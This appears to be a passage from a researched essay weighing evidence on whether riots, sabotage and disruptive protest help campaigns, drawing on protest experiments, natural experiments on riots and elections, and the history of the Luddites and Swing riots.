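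Research on American strikes and riots also deals with demands that a government or employer could meet while remaining in place. A study by Taft and Ross of violent labour disputes up to 1968, cited by Giugni, found little evidence that violence helped unions. Kelly and Snyder found no causal link between the severity of rioting in American cities in the 1960s and black residents' gains in income or jobs. Jennings, however, found some evidence that more riots were associated with more people receiving welfare. Piven and Cloward argue that disruption does force concessions, but that governments usually withdraw them once the turmoil subsides.

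A more recent and much broader study, *Violence, what is it good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wells, 2024), is more favourable to rioting. It used data on protests in 119 countries from 1990 to 2019. Governments made concessions more often in years with more riotous protests, and the strength of the relationship depended on how democratic the country was. Such concessions resemble policy wins much more closely than the fall of a regime does. The researchers think that repeated riots wear down a government's resources and its will to hold out. But people also riot more when their grievances are severe and widely shared, and governments may be responding to those grievances rather than to the riots.

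### From toppling governments to changing policy

Chenoweth acknowledges that the well-known success rates cover only maximalist campaigns, because figures for those are widely available. The rates leave out thousands of campaigns since 1900 that sought policy changes, environmental justice or corporate accountability. Stephan and Chenoweth's original dataset omitted even the American civil rights movement.

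The findings on violent campaigns are the least applicable to anti-technology movements. A typical violent campaign in these data is a civil war, and nothing the Luddites or the Animal Liberation Front did comes close to 1,000 battle deaths. The 26% success rate therefore can't be used to estimate an anti-nuclear group's chances if it cuts a fence or burns an empty building. The research on unarmed violence covers more relevant acts, but often in dictatorships. Egyptian crowds helped their cause by breaking the police force that kept Mubarak in power. Opponents of a crop trial would not gain in the same way from burning a police station, because the minister who could ban the crop does not depend on the police to stay in office.

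A dictator may fall when soldiers refuse to shoot, but a government can cancel a reactor while every police officer still obeys orders. Anti-technology campaigns instead need voters, judges, investors and customers to change sides. In 1995, for example, Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, at sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, German drivers in particular began to avoid Shell's petrol stations, and the company gave up the plan within weeks. Giugni warns that somebody behind the scenes may have influenced the decision, but the boycott at least put pressure on Shell.

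The link between participation and success probably applies in some form to campaigns against a technology, because a larger movement includes more voters and customers, but the specific numbers do not apply. Even the reduced average of 1.3% would mean about 900,000 people in Britain today, far more than most of these campaigns could bring onto the streets. They may not need that many, since they are asking for much less than a change of government.

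Steedly and Foley's finding about displacement suggests that anti-technology movements do not always ask for less from their direct opponent. A hosier who gave the Nottinghamshire Luddites the price they wanted could stay in business, but a company that breeds animals for experiments cannot meet the demands of animal liberationists without closing. If Gamson's groups are a guide, a campaign that seeks to close its opponent will find it harder to win whatever tactics it chooses. A simple comparison of success rates could easily lead readers to blame its methods for failures caused by the difficulty of its goal.

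## Experiments and surveys on public reactions to protest tactics

Campaigns against a technology need support from many people who only read about the protests. Psychologists can study these people's reactions directly by using a *vignette*, a short invented news story about a protest. They write several versions that differ in what the protesters do, and randomly assign each participant one to read. Comparisons of real campaigns can be distorted because movements may turn violent when they are already losing. Random assignment avoids this problem.

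### Support for the protesters and their cause

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total (Dolan, 2020, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*). The researchers defined "extreme" actions as ones that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. More extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and reduced support for its central cause in five.

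Sharing the protesters' politics made little difference to how people reacted. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that the activists had blocked a clinic entrance, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Liberals reacted the same way to anti-Trump demonstrators who had stopped cars on their way to a Trump rally. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme anti-Trump protests even made participants more willing to support Trump.

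Feinberg and colleagues attribute these losses to weaker *identification*, the sense that the protesters are people like oneself. In their account, participants judged the extreme actions immoral, felt less emotional connection with the protesters and therefore identified with them less. The data fit that sequence but do not prove it, because people who had already stopped supporting the protesters might also say they had little in common with them.

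Other evidence suggests that moral judgement matters. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports an experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Respondents were much more likely to support a movement that used nonviolent tactics than one that used violent tactics, mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally better and less because they thought it was more effective. A campaign that adopts nonviolence for strategic reasons may therefore gain support from people who value it on principle, and who are unlikely to accept sabotage even if they are shown that it works.

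Activists may not expect these reactions. In an exploratory pilot study, Feinberg and colleagues surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally believed it would increase public support.

The six experiments included only Americans, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A psychologist quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review expects further research in other countries. "Extreme" is also a broad category, so the overall result does not show how much support a campaign loses by blocking a road, compared with breaking a machine or threatening its owner.

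### Support for moderate groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, on how one group's extreme tactics affect support for a peaceful group in the same movement. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. In one version, the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. In the other, its activists blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations. Support for this second group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about the extreme tactics, and 5.01 among the rest.

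The second experiment, with 1,656 people, concerned climate change. The radicals damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the peaceful group was then 73.2 on a 100-point scale, compared with 69.3 when the other group was peaceful too. The gain in both experiments was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the two sets of studies measured support for different groups. Feinberg and colleagues asked about the movement whose members had used extreme tactics, and about its cause. Simpson and colleagues asked about a peaceful rival. A reader can think less of activists who throw entrails and, by comparison, more of activists who hold placards. The animal rights experiment found both reactions. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95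 points, about four times as much as they raised support for the peaceful group.

Radical demands did not have the same benefit. Participants who read about a group that wanted to end all human use of animals, or to stop using fossil fuels within a year, supported that group much less, but they did not support the moderates significantly more. An anti-technology campaign that makes sweeping demands peacefully is therefore unlikely to help its moderate allies much.

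The two sets of experiments disagree about whether radical tactics affect support for the cause itself. Simpson and colleagues found that these tactics had no effect on people's willingness to eat less meat or on their support for climate policies. However, all their participants also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that the cause had reasonable supporters. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours the moderates, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. If weeks had passed, participants might have remembered only that animal rights activists throw entrails. The experiments also didn't include hostile politicians or newspapers, which could have told participants that the two groups were the same.

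Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea independently in *The Radical Flank*. In their British experiment, 485 participants read about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. When the smaller group harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the larger, peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale, or half a standard deviation. In an American experiment with 455 people, the radical group in a campaign against fracking rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the moderates rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which was not statistically significant. Support for the radicals was clearly lower, at 1.91 when the other group was peaceful and 2.70 when it was violent too.

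The American gain for moderates, 0.16 standard deviations, is about the size that Simpson and colleagues found, but with only about 150 people reading each version, the experiment was too small to detect such an effect reliably. The British result is the unusual one. The stories also differed. American participants read that the two groups had been one until they split over tactics, while the British story mentioned no shared past. This difference may matter to campaigns that expel their militants. Dasch and colleagues suggest that it might explain the different results, but they did not test this.

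*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger French experiment, with a representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants either were in a control group or read about one of four protests: a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. These losses grew as the actions became more extreme. The experiment found no sign that a more moderate climate group benefited, although the sample was probably large enough to detect even the small effect that Simpson and colleagues reported.

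A systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that many studies report gains for moderates. Chamberlain and Madsen judged harm to moderates more likely when the radicals use violence. In the British catering experiment, however, the radicals attacked people and the moderates gained more than in any of the other experiments. Together, the experiments suggest that a violent wing may help moderates slightly or not at all, while reliably making itself unpopular.

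### Whether the cause suffers

Newer climate experiments differ on how disruptive protests affect attitudes toward the cause. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found that Germans disliked activists who obstructed traffic but supported their goals as much as before. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. The blockade reduced support for the activists in both experiments. In the British one, which asked more detailed questions, it also increased concern about climate change and intentions to act. Participants reacted similarly whether the protesters targeted a fossil fuel company or a shopping centre.

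The French experiment is the strongest evidence that the cause can suffer, because it is by far the largest and included a control group. The control group also matters because, as Ozden objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, vignettes give extreme and moderate protests the same audience, whereas in real life extreme protests usually get much more coverage. The American political scientist Omar Wasow measured this for the civil rights era. According to PRI (2020), protests where both police and protesters were violent received almost three times as much coverage in the *New York Times* as protests where both were peaceful.

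Extra coverage helps a movement only if people who read it end up more supportive than people who never heard about the protest. If reading about sabotage lowers support, tripling the number of readers triples the loss. Comparing an extreme protest with a moderate one cannot show whether coverage helps, because both might raise support or both might lower it.

In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt reports preliminary results from a British trial. The researchers collected mainstream news articles about disruptive environmental protests over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They then compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with a control group of 649 who had not. Readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems. They were also slightly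 more likely to support environmental policies (up 3% from a baseline of 47%), but less likely to call themselves environmentalists (down 5% from 54%). Concern about climate change did not measurably change. The researchers asked twelve colleagues whether policy support or environmentalist identity mattered more. Six leaned towards policy support, one towards identity, and five thought it too uncertain to say.

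In the French experiment, a story about an extreme protest lowered support for climate policy compared with no story, while in the British trial it raised support slightly. The samples came from different countries, and the British articles described real protests, mostly disruption by Just Stop Oil. The trial therefore provides some evidence in favor of disruptive protest but little evidence about sabotage.

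Nylund suggests that support for climate action may be resilient because so many people already regard the problem as urgent. People may have less settled views about AI, and no published experiment seems to have tested how they react to different tactics in protests against it. The closest studies address other questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that rated messages about AI risk. Conservatives and liberals both responded well to a message that began with present harms, such as lost jobs, and moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment. But people who like a message may still object to the protester delivering it.

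### The motorway blockade of November 2022

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil members spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, to press the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7% within two weeks, according to the Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which funds protests of this kind. Ostarek and colleagues attribute the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil.

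The blockade was disruptive but nonviolent, so even if it helped Friends of the Earth, the result is not evidence that property destruction would help too. Unlike the 1978 Seabrook telephone survey, this study had figures from before the protest. But people all over Britain heard about the blockade, so there was no unaffected comparison group. The annual United Nations climate conference took place during the same two weeks and may have increased support for environmental groups.

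Earlier surveys by Social Change Lab also found little sign of harm. YouGov polled about 2,000 people for the organisation on each of three dates around the Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion protests of April 2022, and support for climate policies did not fall.

### Riots, sabotage and votes

Surveys conducted around the time of nonviolent blockades can't show how the public reacts to violence. To study that, researchers look for *natural experiments*, which are real events whose timing or location is close enough to random to allow a fair comparison.

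*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examined how Black-led protests affected American presidential elections between 1964 and 1972. PoliSciData reports that nonviolent protests, especially ones that met with repression, were associated with a rise of 1.6% to 2.5% in the Democratic vote share in nearby counties, and that violent protests in 1968 probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide the election. To separate the effect of riots from that of living in a troubled area, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise change how they vote seven months later. One weakness of this method is that rain falls on whole regions at once, and those regions may differ politically.

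Newspapers seem to have played a part in how protests affected public opinion. In Science News' *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, Wasow explains that nonviolent protests tended to produce front-page headlines about civil rights, while violent ones produced headlines with words such as "riot". Public concern then shifted in the same direction as the headlines. But the political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the result too freely to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

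Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that a riot can also help. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* compared votes on education funding before and after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, which took place weeks before an election. Voters in the area became markedly more liberal on school funding, probably mainly because the riot had mobilised both Black and white residents. The rise in participation was still visible more than a decade later. Wasow had measured how white voters across the country chose a president, whereas Los Angeles voters were deciding whether to spend money on their own schools, and many of them may already have sympathised with the rioters' grievances.

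Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) were running a survey in Barcelona in May 2016 when a riot broke out after police evicted squatters from an occupied bank. Support for the city's anti-austerity movement, which had been largely peaceful, was 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riot than among those interviewed before it. Support hardly changed among core supporters, so the drop came from people the movement still had to persuade. The survey measured reactions soon after the riot and cannot show how long the damage lasted.

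Dasch and colleagues cite two further studies with opposite implications. Farrer and Klein (2022) found that the Green Party received fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage. This is the most relevant result for anti-technology campaigns, because it concerns attacks on property and voters punished a party that had not carried them out. Shuman and colleagues (2022) studied the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests and estimated that conservatives were more supportive of the movement's main policy goals if there had been both violent and nonviolent protests nearby.

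### What a newspaper vignette cannot show

Participants in a vignette experiment read about a protest once and answer questions a few minutes later. An experiment that used an article from the first month of Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign would therefore have missed later changes in what the British public read. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, followed the coverage through the whole campaign. In a sample of articles from April 2022, the great majority quoted the activists. By June 2023 that share had roughly halved, and newspapers were quoting annoyed members of the public and affected businesses more often.

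Vignettes also tend to explain what the protesters want, which coverage of real protests often failed to do. In July 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked a non-representative sample of 250 people about Just Stop Oil. Although 83% had heard of the group, only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. In a separate survey, 16% had a favourable view of the group.

Politicians and editors also react to protests, and their reactions can influence the public more than the protests themselves. Ministers used Just Stop Oil to attack the opposition Labour Party, which wanted to ban new oil and gas licences. The energy secretary called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Opinion moved against a ban in the summer of 2023, mainly among Conservative voters, but had moved back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments, including those about energy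 security, probably caused the temporary shift. Few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding, so its protests are a less likely explanation.

Newspapers may also judge the same tactic differently depending on the cause. The *Daily Mail* regularly called Just Stop Oil members "eco-zealots". In the same period, it used "masked maverick" for a man who cut down cameras that enforced a charge on polluting cars in London. He had destroyed public property, while Just Stop Oil mostly blocked roads and interrupted events. One newspaper's coverage is limited evidence, but it suggests that editors can be sympathetic to saboteurs whose targets they already dislike.

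Vignettes also cannot measure state repression. Dasch and colleagues mention research by Tompkins that linked radical flanks to political progress, but also to more repression of both moderates and radicals. In July 2024 a British court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison. In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29% of the public favoured prison for "non-violent but disruptive protest", yet a majority approved of the Just Stop Oil sentences when a 2024 poll asked specifically about them. The group's unpopularity may have made harsh punishment easier for the public to accept, even though its members had stayed nonviolent. But that unpopularity did not start the trend towards tougher laws. In February 2022, before most people had heard of Just Stop Oil, 63% already supported criminalising tactics such as blocking roads.

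A change in attitudes also does not necessarily lead to a change in policy. Just Stop Oil announced the end of its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying that it had won its demand for a ban on new licences. The group was still deeply unpopular, and there had been no lasting shift in public opinion on the licences. Its protests coincided with more press coverage of licensing, and both main parties took public positions on the issue. Berglund and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests.

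## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The English machine-breakers had no commitment to nonviolence, so their history cannot show what such a commitment achieves. But machine-breaking can be roughly compared with petitioning Parliament, forming unions and striking, because workers in the same trades used those methods with the same employers and governments.

### Nottinghamshire: broken frames and a capital crime

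In the Midlands stocking trade, merchants called hosiers rented out knitting frames to villagers and paid them by the piece. By 1811 war had closed many foreign markets and food was expensive. Some hosiers cut the knitters' pay or sold "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide knitted cloth. From March 1811 knitters broke the frames of hosiers who did either, and by February 1812 they had destroyed about a thousand.

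The government eventually used 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites across the country. Hobsbawm pointed out in *The machine breakers* (1952) that this was far more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in the Peninsula in 1808. Ministers also proposed to hang frame-breakers, whom the courts could previously transport for up to 14 years. UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act* covered anyone who broke into a house or workshop, by day or night, intending to destroy knitted goods or the machines that made them.

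The bill met opposition in both Houses. Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, the official record of the Commons debate, reports that one member had hoped to support the government because of the alarming situation in Nottinghamshire, but could not bring himself to vote for the bill. In the Lords, the poet Byron attacked it in his first speech. The Earl of Carlisle wanted to try a companion bill on local policing first. According to Hansard, Earl Grosvenor predicted that the death penalty would only make "the cunning more cunning, the mysterious more mysterious", as offenders learned to hide better.

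Frame-breaking in Nottinghamshire had largely stopped before the act became law in March 1812, so hangings cannot explain the lull, though the prospect of them may have helped. The historian E. P. Thompson also credited the troops and the Luddites' own partial success. By his account, most hosiers had agreed to pay better prices, and wages had risen by as much as two shillings a week. In December 1813 the government moved to replace the death penalty with transportation for life. In Hansard's *Frame Breakers' Bill*, one member objected that even this was unnecessary because the disturbances had ceased. Further attacks followed, and Parliament restored the death penalty in 1817.

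### Yorkshire: Rawfolds Mill and the killing of William Horsfall

The Yorkshire Luddites were mostly croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. Unlike the Nottinghamshire knitters, they were fighting a machine that replaced them. For years they and their counterparts in the West of England had asked Parliament to enforce old statutes against cloth-finishing machinery, but in 1809 Parliament repealed the statutes instead. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* describes a wider pattern in which Parliament dropped many laws on wages, apprenticeship and machines despite workers' appeals, and banned trade unions in 1799. The croppers turned to violence after petitioning had failed, so it is unfair to blame all their later losses on the violence.

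William Cartwright had installed shearing frames at Rawfolds Mill. By the end of February 1812, according to Luddite Bicentenary (2012), he expected trouble and was sleeping in the mill's counting house instead of at his home a quarter of a mile away. On the night of 11 April more than a hundred men attacked the mill. Cartwright, a few workmen and some soldiers fired on them from inside. The attackers failed to get in, and two of them died of their wounds. On 28 April four men ambushed another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from Huddersfield and shot him dead.

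In January 1813 a special court sat at York, and the authorities hanged 17 men, none of them for breaking a knitting frame. They hanged three for Horsfall's murder and the other 14 eight days later. Five of the 14 had taken part in the Rawfolds attack, and nine had robbed people of weapons, money or goods.

Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames. In Yorkshire, Benjamin Walker, one of the four men in the ambush, testified against the others, but he did so to save himself from the gallows. His testimony is therefore poor evidence that neighbours who protect machine-breakers will not protect killers. The killing did not save the croppers' trade. Shearing frames spread quickly in Yorkshire after the trials, and within a generation hand-cropping had almost disappeared.

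### Gravenor Henson's lawful campaign

As frame-breaking died down in Nottinghamshire, the knitters turned to Parliament. Gravenor Henson, a Nottingham knitter, and the United Committee of Framework-knitters spent more than five months lobbying for a bill that would regulate how hosiers paid their workers and ban cut-ups. A version of the bill passed the Commons, but the Lords rejected it in one afternoon on 24 July 1812.

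Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the peers' speeches on the bill. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that a minimum wage would hurt the workers, because masters would dismiss them when trade was slack. He also thought it monstrous to ban a cheap article that people wanted to buy. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, recommended *laisser faire* and said that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery. Lord Holland and Viscount Sidmouth agreed. The peers then postponed the bill for three months, which was the usual way of rejecting a bill.

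None of the four speakers mentioned frame-breaking, and three praised the good intentions of the bill's supporters. They objected to any law that interfered in bargains between masters and workers, and they would probably have rejected the bill even if nobody had ever broken a frame. The knitters received compliments for their good behaviour during the campaign, but it didn't win them any votes. Both Houses debated another framework knitters' bill in 1819, but cut-ups stayed on the market.

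Henson did better outside Parliament. According to Knitting Together's *Union Society of Framework Knitters*, the union he formed in 1812 was established in Nottinghamshire and Derbyshire by December and spread as far as London and Tewkesbury. It demanded minimum rates and called strikes against employers who refused to pay them. By 1814 it was one of the most successful early unions.

In a letter that year, the town clerk of Nottingham explained where strikes worked. The knitters were striking against the firm of J. and George Ray, which mainly employed men who owned their own frames, so the firm had nothing to knit with when they stopped work. Most hosiers owned the frames and rented them out, which gave them much more control over their workers. The clerk thought breaking frames was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on those hosiers.

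Henson's union was peaceful but illegal. In the summer of 1814 employers had some of its officers prosecuted. The union collapsed, and a few knitters went back to breaking frames. In 1817 the government held Henson for months without trial. Lawful petitioning and peaceful strikes carried much less risk than attacking a mill, but they did not protect campaigners from repression.

Neither the frame-breakers nor the union got a law passed. The frame-breakers apparently won higher pay for a time, and the union may have kept rates up for two years after that. But the two gains are hard to separate, because a hosier who negotiated with Henson in 1813 could remember that other hosiers' frames had been broken in 1811.

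### "Collective bargaining by riot"

In a 1952 essay, the British Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm argued that machine-breaking had been an ordinary method of industrial dispute since the seventeenth century, and called it "collective bargaining by riot". He was responding to colleagues who still regarded Luddism as a pointless frenzy. The wreckers attacked whatever property its owner would be hurt most by losing, which might be a loom, a load of cloth or a hayrick, and they often had no objection to the machines themselves.

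In Hobsbawm's account, workers who had no strike fund and lived scattered across many villages could put pressure on employers by wrecking machinery. A small employer risked losing his capital as well as a few weeks' profit. Wrecking also enforced a strike, because strike-breakers could not work a pit whose winding gear was broken.

He gives several examples of success. In the 1740s Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery during riots that won them a sizeable wage rise. In 1765 miners smashed machines and set fire to coal, and won the freedom to choose a new employer when their annual contracts ended. The effect could also last beyond the riot. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he thought owners in the north-east could not cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines.

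In 1726 and 1727, West of England weavers broke into houses and destroyed cloth and tools. The government regretted that employers had antagonised the weavers by arresting rioters, and suggested that the two sides draw up a proper petition. Parliament then approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted in return for a perfunctory apology for the riots. The Luddites used much the same methods, but by 1812 the government firmly supported the employers and no longer saw itself as a mediator.

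Hobsbawm accepts that wrecking could not hold back industrial capitalism as a whole, but thinks it sometimes delayed new technology locally. Wiltshire shearmen burned ricks, barns and mills in 1802, and according to an 1816 petition, Trowbridge had none of the new finishing machines during the war.

Later historians have built on and challenged this work, as Randall describes in a retrospect on *Captain Swing*, the 1969 book by Hobsbawm and George Rudé about the farm labourers' riots of 1830. Critics often object that *Captain Swing* fits many separate local disputes into a single story of working-class resistance. Hobsbawm's essay also gathers examples of success without counting the failures, so it shows that wrecking could work but not how often it did. The Trowbridge evidence comes from a petition against the machines. Hobsbawm admits that he cannot tell how much of the delay was due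 to the workers and how much to employers who also disliked the machines. Some Lancashire wool merchants and manufacturers, for example, passed resolutions against power looms years before anyone smashed one.

### The Swing riots and threshing machines

Farm labourers in the south and east of England depended on threshing, or beating grain from its husks, for up to half their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines. Over the following months riots and fires broke out across most of England, and landowners received threatening letters signed in the name of a mythical "Captain Swing". Hobsbawm and Rudé listed 1,475 incidents, but later researchers have found about twice as many. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

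Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. They used farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to locate the machines, and compared 9,674 parishes. There were riots in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the others. The comparison alone does not prove that machines caused riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry.

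Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and it was harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil therefore had more machines, for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood, and they also had more riots. Using this method, the researchers estimated that one extra machine led to about six and a half more riots, compared with fewer than half a riot in a simple comparison of parishes. They attribute much of the gap to machines missing from their data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements.

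The larger estimate is valid only if soil affected rioting solely through threshing machines. That may not be true, because wheat districts may also have had larger farms or less winter work. But lighter soil was not associated with more unrest before 1830, which supports the assumption. The study is good evidence that the machines provoked riots, though Voth compared the riots to a wildfire when he spoke to the American Economic Association. He said that someone always throws a match, and the question is why the forest was dry. The study's method cannot show what the labourers gained by rioting.

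Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830 gained more than any other machine-breakers. Farmers soon withdrew the wage increases they had conceded, but threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Some farmers had left their machines out in the open for the crowd to break, and many magistrates had advised farmers to stop using them. The home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to remind the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. Farmers also had a financial reason to go back to hand-threshing, because they paid the local tax that supported unemployed labourers. Some of what a machine saved them in winter wages went to supporting the men it had put out of work.

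The Swing riots probably delayed threshing machines in some districts, but nobody has shown by how much. In the abstract of a 2019 draft, Caprettini and Voth reported that areas with riots adopted technology and filed patents more slowly for decades afterwards. The article they published the following year left this finding out. Even if the finding is correct, the riots may not have caused the slowdown, because riot areas differed from the rest of England in other ways. Machines provoked more unrest in parishes far from manufacturing towns, and such places might have produced fewer patents in any case.

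### The punishment of the rioters

The labourers killed nobody, but the state punished them on a much larger scale than it had the Luddites. The Peel Web counts 1,976 trials. According to Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing*, the courts sentenced 252 people to death, of whom 19 were executed, and sent 644 to prison. Beckett's *Swing riots* also gives 19 executions but more than 700 prison sentences. Counts of people transported to Australia range from 447 to nearly 500. The Tasmanian Family History Society traces 336 to Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania) and 148 to New South Wales, and 32 of these people died in custody or under sentence.

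Punishment varied more between courts than these totals show. Local magistrates had to go on living among the people they tried, and they acquitted many of them. The harshest sentences came from special courts set up by the central government. In Hampshire, one such court tried about 300 men and sentenced 101 to death, though only three were hanged.

A new government took office in November 1830, led by the Whigs, who wanted a limited reform of Parliament. According to the University of Warwick's *Captain Swing*, the new government dealt with the rioters more firmly than its predecessor had, and could count on wider public support because it was willing to press for reform.

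### Riots, petitions and the Reform Act of 1832

The Great Reform Act of 1832 is the largest political change that historians have linked to the Swing riots, although few rioters had asked for it. The Act took seats in the Commons from tiny boroughs, gave many of them to industrial towns, and roughly doubled the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the population. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots had frightened voters into supporting reform.

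England held general elections in the summer of 1830, before most of the riots, and in the spring of 1831, after them, which allowed a good test of whether the riots helped reformers. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform. Between the two elections, the average share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and found that reformers gained more where there had been more riots. By their simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of the national rise.

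Reformers might have done well in those places anyway, but the number of nearby riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, and earlier food and labour riots did not predict those of 1831. Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using a constituency's travel time from the village of Sevenoaks, which partly determined how many riots occurred nearby because the riots had spread along the roads from Kent. This estimate was about five times as large, but it is less reliable because places near Sevenoaks are also near London, and the researchers could only partly allow for that.

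They attribute the result to fear of revolution. In their view, voters who had seen ricks burning nearby hoped that a modest reform would keep the middle classes from siding with the poor. This resembles a positive radical flank effect, except that the labourers and the Whigs belonged to different movements with different aims. The labourers did not get the vote, and the government they had helped to strengthen transported them.

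The election was only one of five obstacles to the reform. Before it, on 22 March 1831, the Commons had approved the bill in principle by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* compares how 466 English members voted that night with the petitions from their constituencies and the size of peaceful and violent protests in their counties. Rural riots made no difference. Urban violence appeared to increase support for the bill when tested alone, but not when the model also included petitions and peaceful reform meetings, which still mattered.

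These protests did not occur at random, so local differences missing from the model could explain part of the result. To check this, Aidt and Franck tested whether the same protests predicted votes on earlier reform bills in 1810 and 1822, and found that they did not. Urban violence may still have been important in such a close vote. When they tested it alone, they estimated that a moderate increase would have won over eight to eleven more members.

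The two studies reach different conclusions about the Swing riots partly because they cover different people. The voters of 1831 lived in market towns surrounded by the riots, while many members of Parliament had spent that winter in London. The violence influenced people who saw it nearby and feared more of it, and the peaceful campaign influenced legislators who had to decide on a specific bill. Petitions worked in 1831 but had failed for Henson and the knitters in 1812. The reformers had the government's support and many property owners among their petitioners, while the knitters were asking Parliament for something that the leaders of both parties rejected on principle.

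### How "Luddite" became an insult

The machine-breakers lost more in reputation than in wages. When Lord Liverpool defended machinery in July 1812, he was responding to a bill about pay and poorly made stockings that would not have banned any machines. Hobsbawm thought Victorian writers such as Samuel Smiles exaggerated the riots because Manchester's manufacturers liked to see themselves as heroes who had overcome them. The economist David Ricardo had considered the workers' fear of machines justified, but his view did little to change the popular story.

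Robert Skidelsky, a historian of economics, wrote in Project Syndicate (2014) that people had some sympathy for the Luddites' suffering but none for their arguments, because they took the Luddites to be rejecting progress. Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* notes that their name still describes anyone who opposes a new technology. Even critics who have never damaged anything are called Luddites, including, recently, critics of AI. In 1959 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", accusing them only of failing to understand the industrial revolution.

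## The split over fence-cutting at the Seabrook nuclear plant

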